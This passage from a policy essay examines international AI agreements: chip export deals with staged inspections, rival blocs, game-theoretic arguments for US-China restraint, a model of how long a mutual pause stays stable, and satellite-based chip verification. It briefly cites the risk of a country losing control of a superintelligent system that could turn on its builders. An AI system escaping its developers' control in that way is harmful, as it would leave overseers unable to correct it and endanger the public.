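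An AI agreement would have neither of these advantages, because labs have no safe substitute that does everything a frontier model does, and a secret training run leaves nothing in the air for monitors to detect. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but inspecting AI chips alone would not show whether they train a medical assistant or a model that hacks banks. Thieves can also copy a stolen model in minutes.

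But chips are easier to withhold than uranium or CFCs, because so few companies can make the best ones. Chips also go out of date. The Carnegie model assumes that data centres replace them every four years, so a country that wants to stay near the frontier has to keep buying new ones.

### After the chips arrive

Buyers still have some reason to keep their promises after delivery because they will need new chips, but that reason weakens as more of their order arrives. Once Qatar has received 200,000 chips, a threat to stop deliveries affects only the last 100,000 and later replacements. Suppliers can keep more leverage by delivering in stages, with an inspection before each one. The November rule also continues to apply after export. According to Morrison Foerster, a data centre that starts selling large amounts of compute to Chinese companies needs a licence even if its owner took no part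 in the original sale.

Enforcing safeguards against a partner will be awkward. American companies will operate up to two thirds of the chips in Qatar, which gives Washington some control over those chips, but the companies would also lobby hard against any penalty that left their data centres without new equipment. Chips abroad are also exposed to war. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026.

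Countries that dislike the terms could form their own bloc. China is promoting a World AI Cooperation Organization, and France and the Emirates are planning a data centre venture worth more than $30 billion. China has few chips to offer because it can't yet meet its own demand, but it can already offer good open-weight models, which anyone can download without accepting inspections. A chip club will therefore have the most leverage in the next few years, and strict terms will be harder to maintain once buyers have a decent alternative.

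The deals can also spread the capability they are meant to control. A country that owns 100,000 chips can train models as well as use them, and may later decide to compete. Selling access to a model instead is safer, because the developer can watch for misuse and cut off a customer. But a buyer might reasonably fear being cut off for political reasons, particularly after the Commerce Department took two Anthropic models off public sale in June. Governments that want more countries to accept model access without chips would have to make that access hard to withdraw arbitrarily.

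### Whether rivals would accept mutual restraint

Clubs that offer access to chips and models in return for safeguards do not cover the most important case, the United States and China, because both can develop frontier AI and neither will accept rules set by the other. The two countries have made one small agreement. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement required no inspections and few concessions from either side.

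In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons for joint restraint. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival might attack the project before it was finished. A system able to defeat a superpower's military could also destroy the country that built it if that country lost control of it. Even if the country kept control, the system would give a few people enough power to threaten democracy at home.

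In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country therefore does better by racing only if it expects its rival to race. With these numbers, it should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that the other will too, so even very imperfect verification could be enough.

The argument depends on valuing racing alone at only 2. A government that believes it would keep control of superintelligence and dominate its rival might value racing alone at 12, and it would then race even if it were certain the other side had stopped. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find that a joint moratorium becomes stable only when governments think losing control would be costly enough. They think the room for a moratorium is limited now but growing. In some of their cases,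 the leader prefers to pause, while the country behind races on in the hope of overtaking it. Mutual restraint is easier when the winner gains a smaller advantage, which supports O'Keefe's idea of sharing the benefits.

### Why an agreement may have a time limit

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a foreign rival to the takeoff model used in earlier papers. The rival starts six months behind the leader and needs 12 months to catch up if the leader stops, in line with the AI Futures Project's estimates for China. The model implies that 81% of the rival's initial progress comes from the leader's ideas.

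Acting alone can backfire in this model. The AI Futures Project's risk cap and its rule on using older models for research both make the leader's development safer. But they slow the leader most near the end, when the follower can catch up by building dangerous models of its own. The total chance of catastrophe rises from 80% in an open race to 97% with the cap and 87% with the older-model rule. Giving 25% of compute to safety and 5% to capability research lowers it to 41%. If China is racing, these increases are a serious objection to the cap and the older-model rule.

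If both countries pause capability research for two years and continue safety research, the chance falls to 7%. That assumes the first country to finish can end the danger from the other, perhaps by using its AI for defence. Without that assumption, the chance is 79%.

Data centres keep growing during the pause. Gan assumes compute doubles every six months, so a country that cheats later has more chips and catches up sooner. In this model, each country values cooperation at 2.5, an open race at 1.0 and a successful secret advance at 3.2. A country caught in time ends up in the open race, so it gains nothing on average by cheating if the chance of being caught in time is at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or 32%. As the time needed to catch up shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep the chance that high.

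| Months into the pause | Time for the follower to catch up (months) | Average time in which inspectors must find cheating (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 |

Faster detection costs more, and at the prices Gan uses, neither country will pay to bring the average detection time below 18 months. Cooperation therefore stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. This limit rises to 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much, and to 25.5 months with a verified promise to do equal safety research. It falls to 10.9 months if the leader needs two months to restart its own work. Countries with equal compute can't start an agreement at all unless monitoring is cheaper.

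The idea of a clock is more convincing than any of these dates. Gan chose the payoffs as an illustration, and if the takeoff model's own risks replace them, cooperation works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, an open race would be so dangerous that the leader wouldn't restart even if it caught its rival cheating, so threatening to restart wouldn't deter the rival. The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, although the leader still finishes first in its main example.

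Gan's result suggests that a pause should limit chips as well as research. If compute stopped growing, the time needed to catch up would stop shrinking. Governments might resist because hospitals and businesses use the same chips, but slowing that growth would still help.

Counting chips would also make inspection easier. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide inspection into watching declared chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones, and they expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. If the compute needed for a given model keeps halving every eight months, a project that needs 80,000 H100s today could need only 10,000 in two years, which satellites might miss.

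Trust between the two governments may take longer than that to develop. They could start recording where new chips go before they agree on any pause, which would leave fewer hidden chips to look for later. Both would have to give up some secrecy, and China would have to open its own chip factories to the count.
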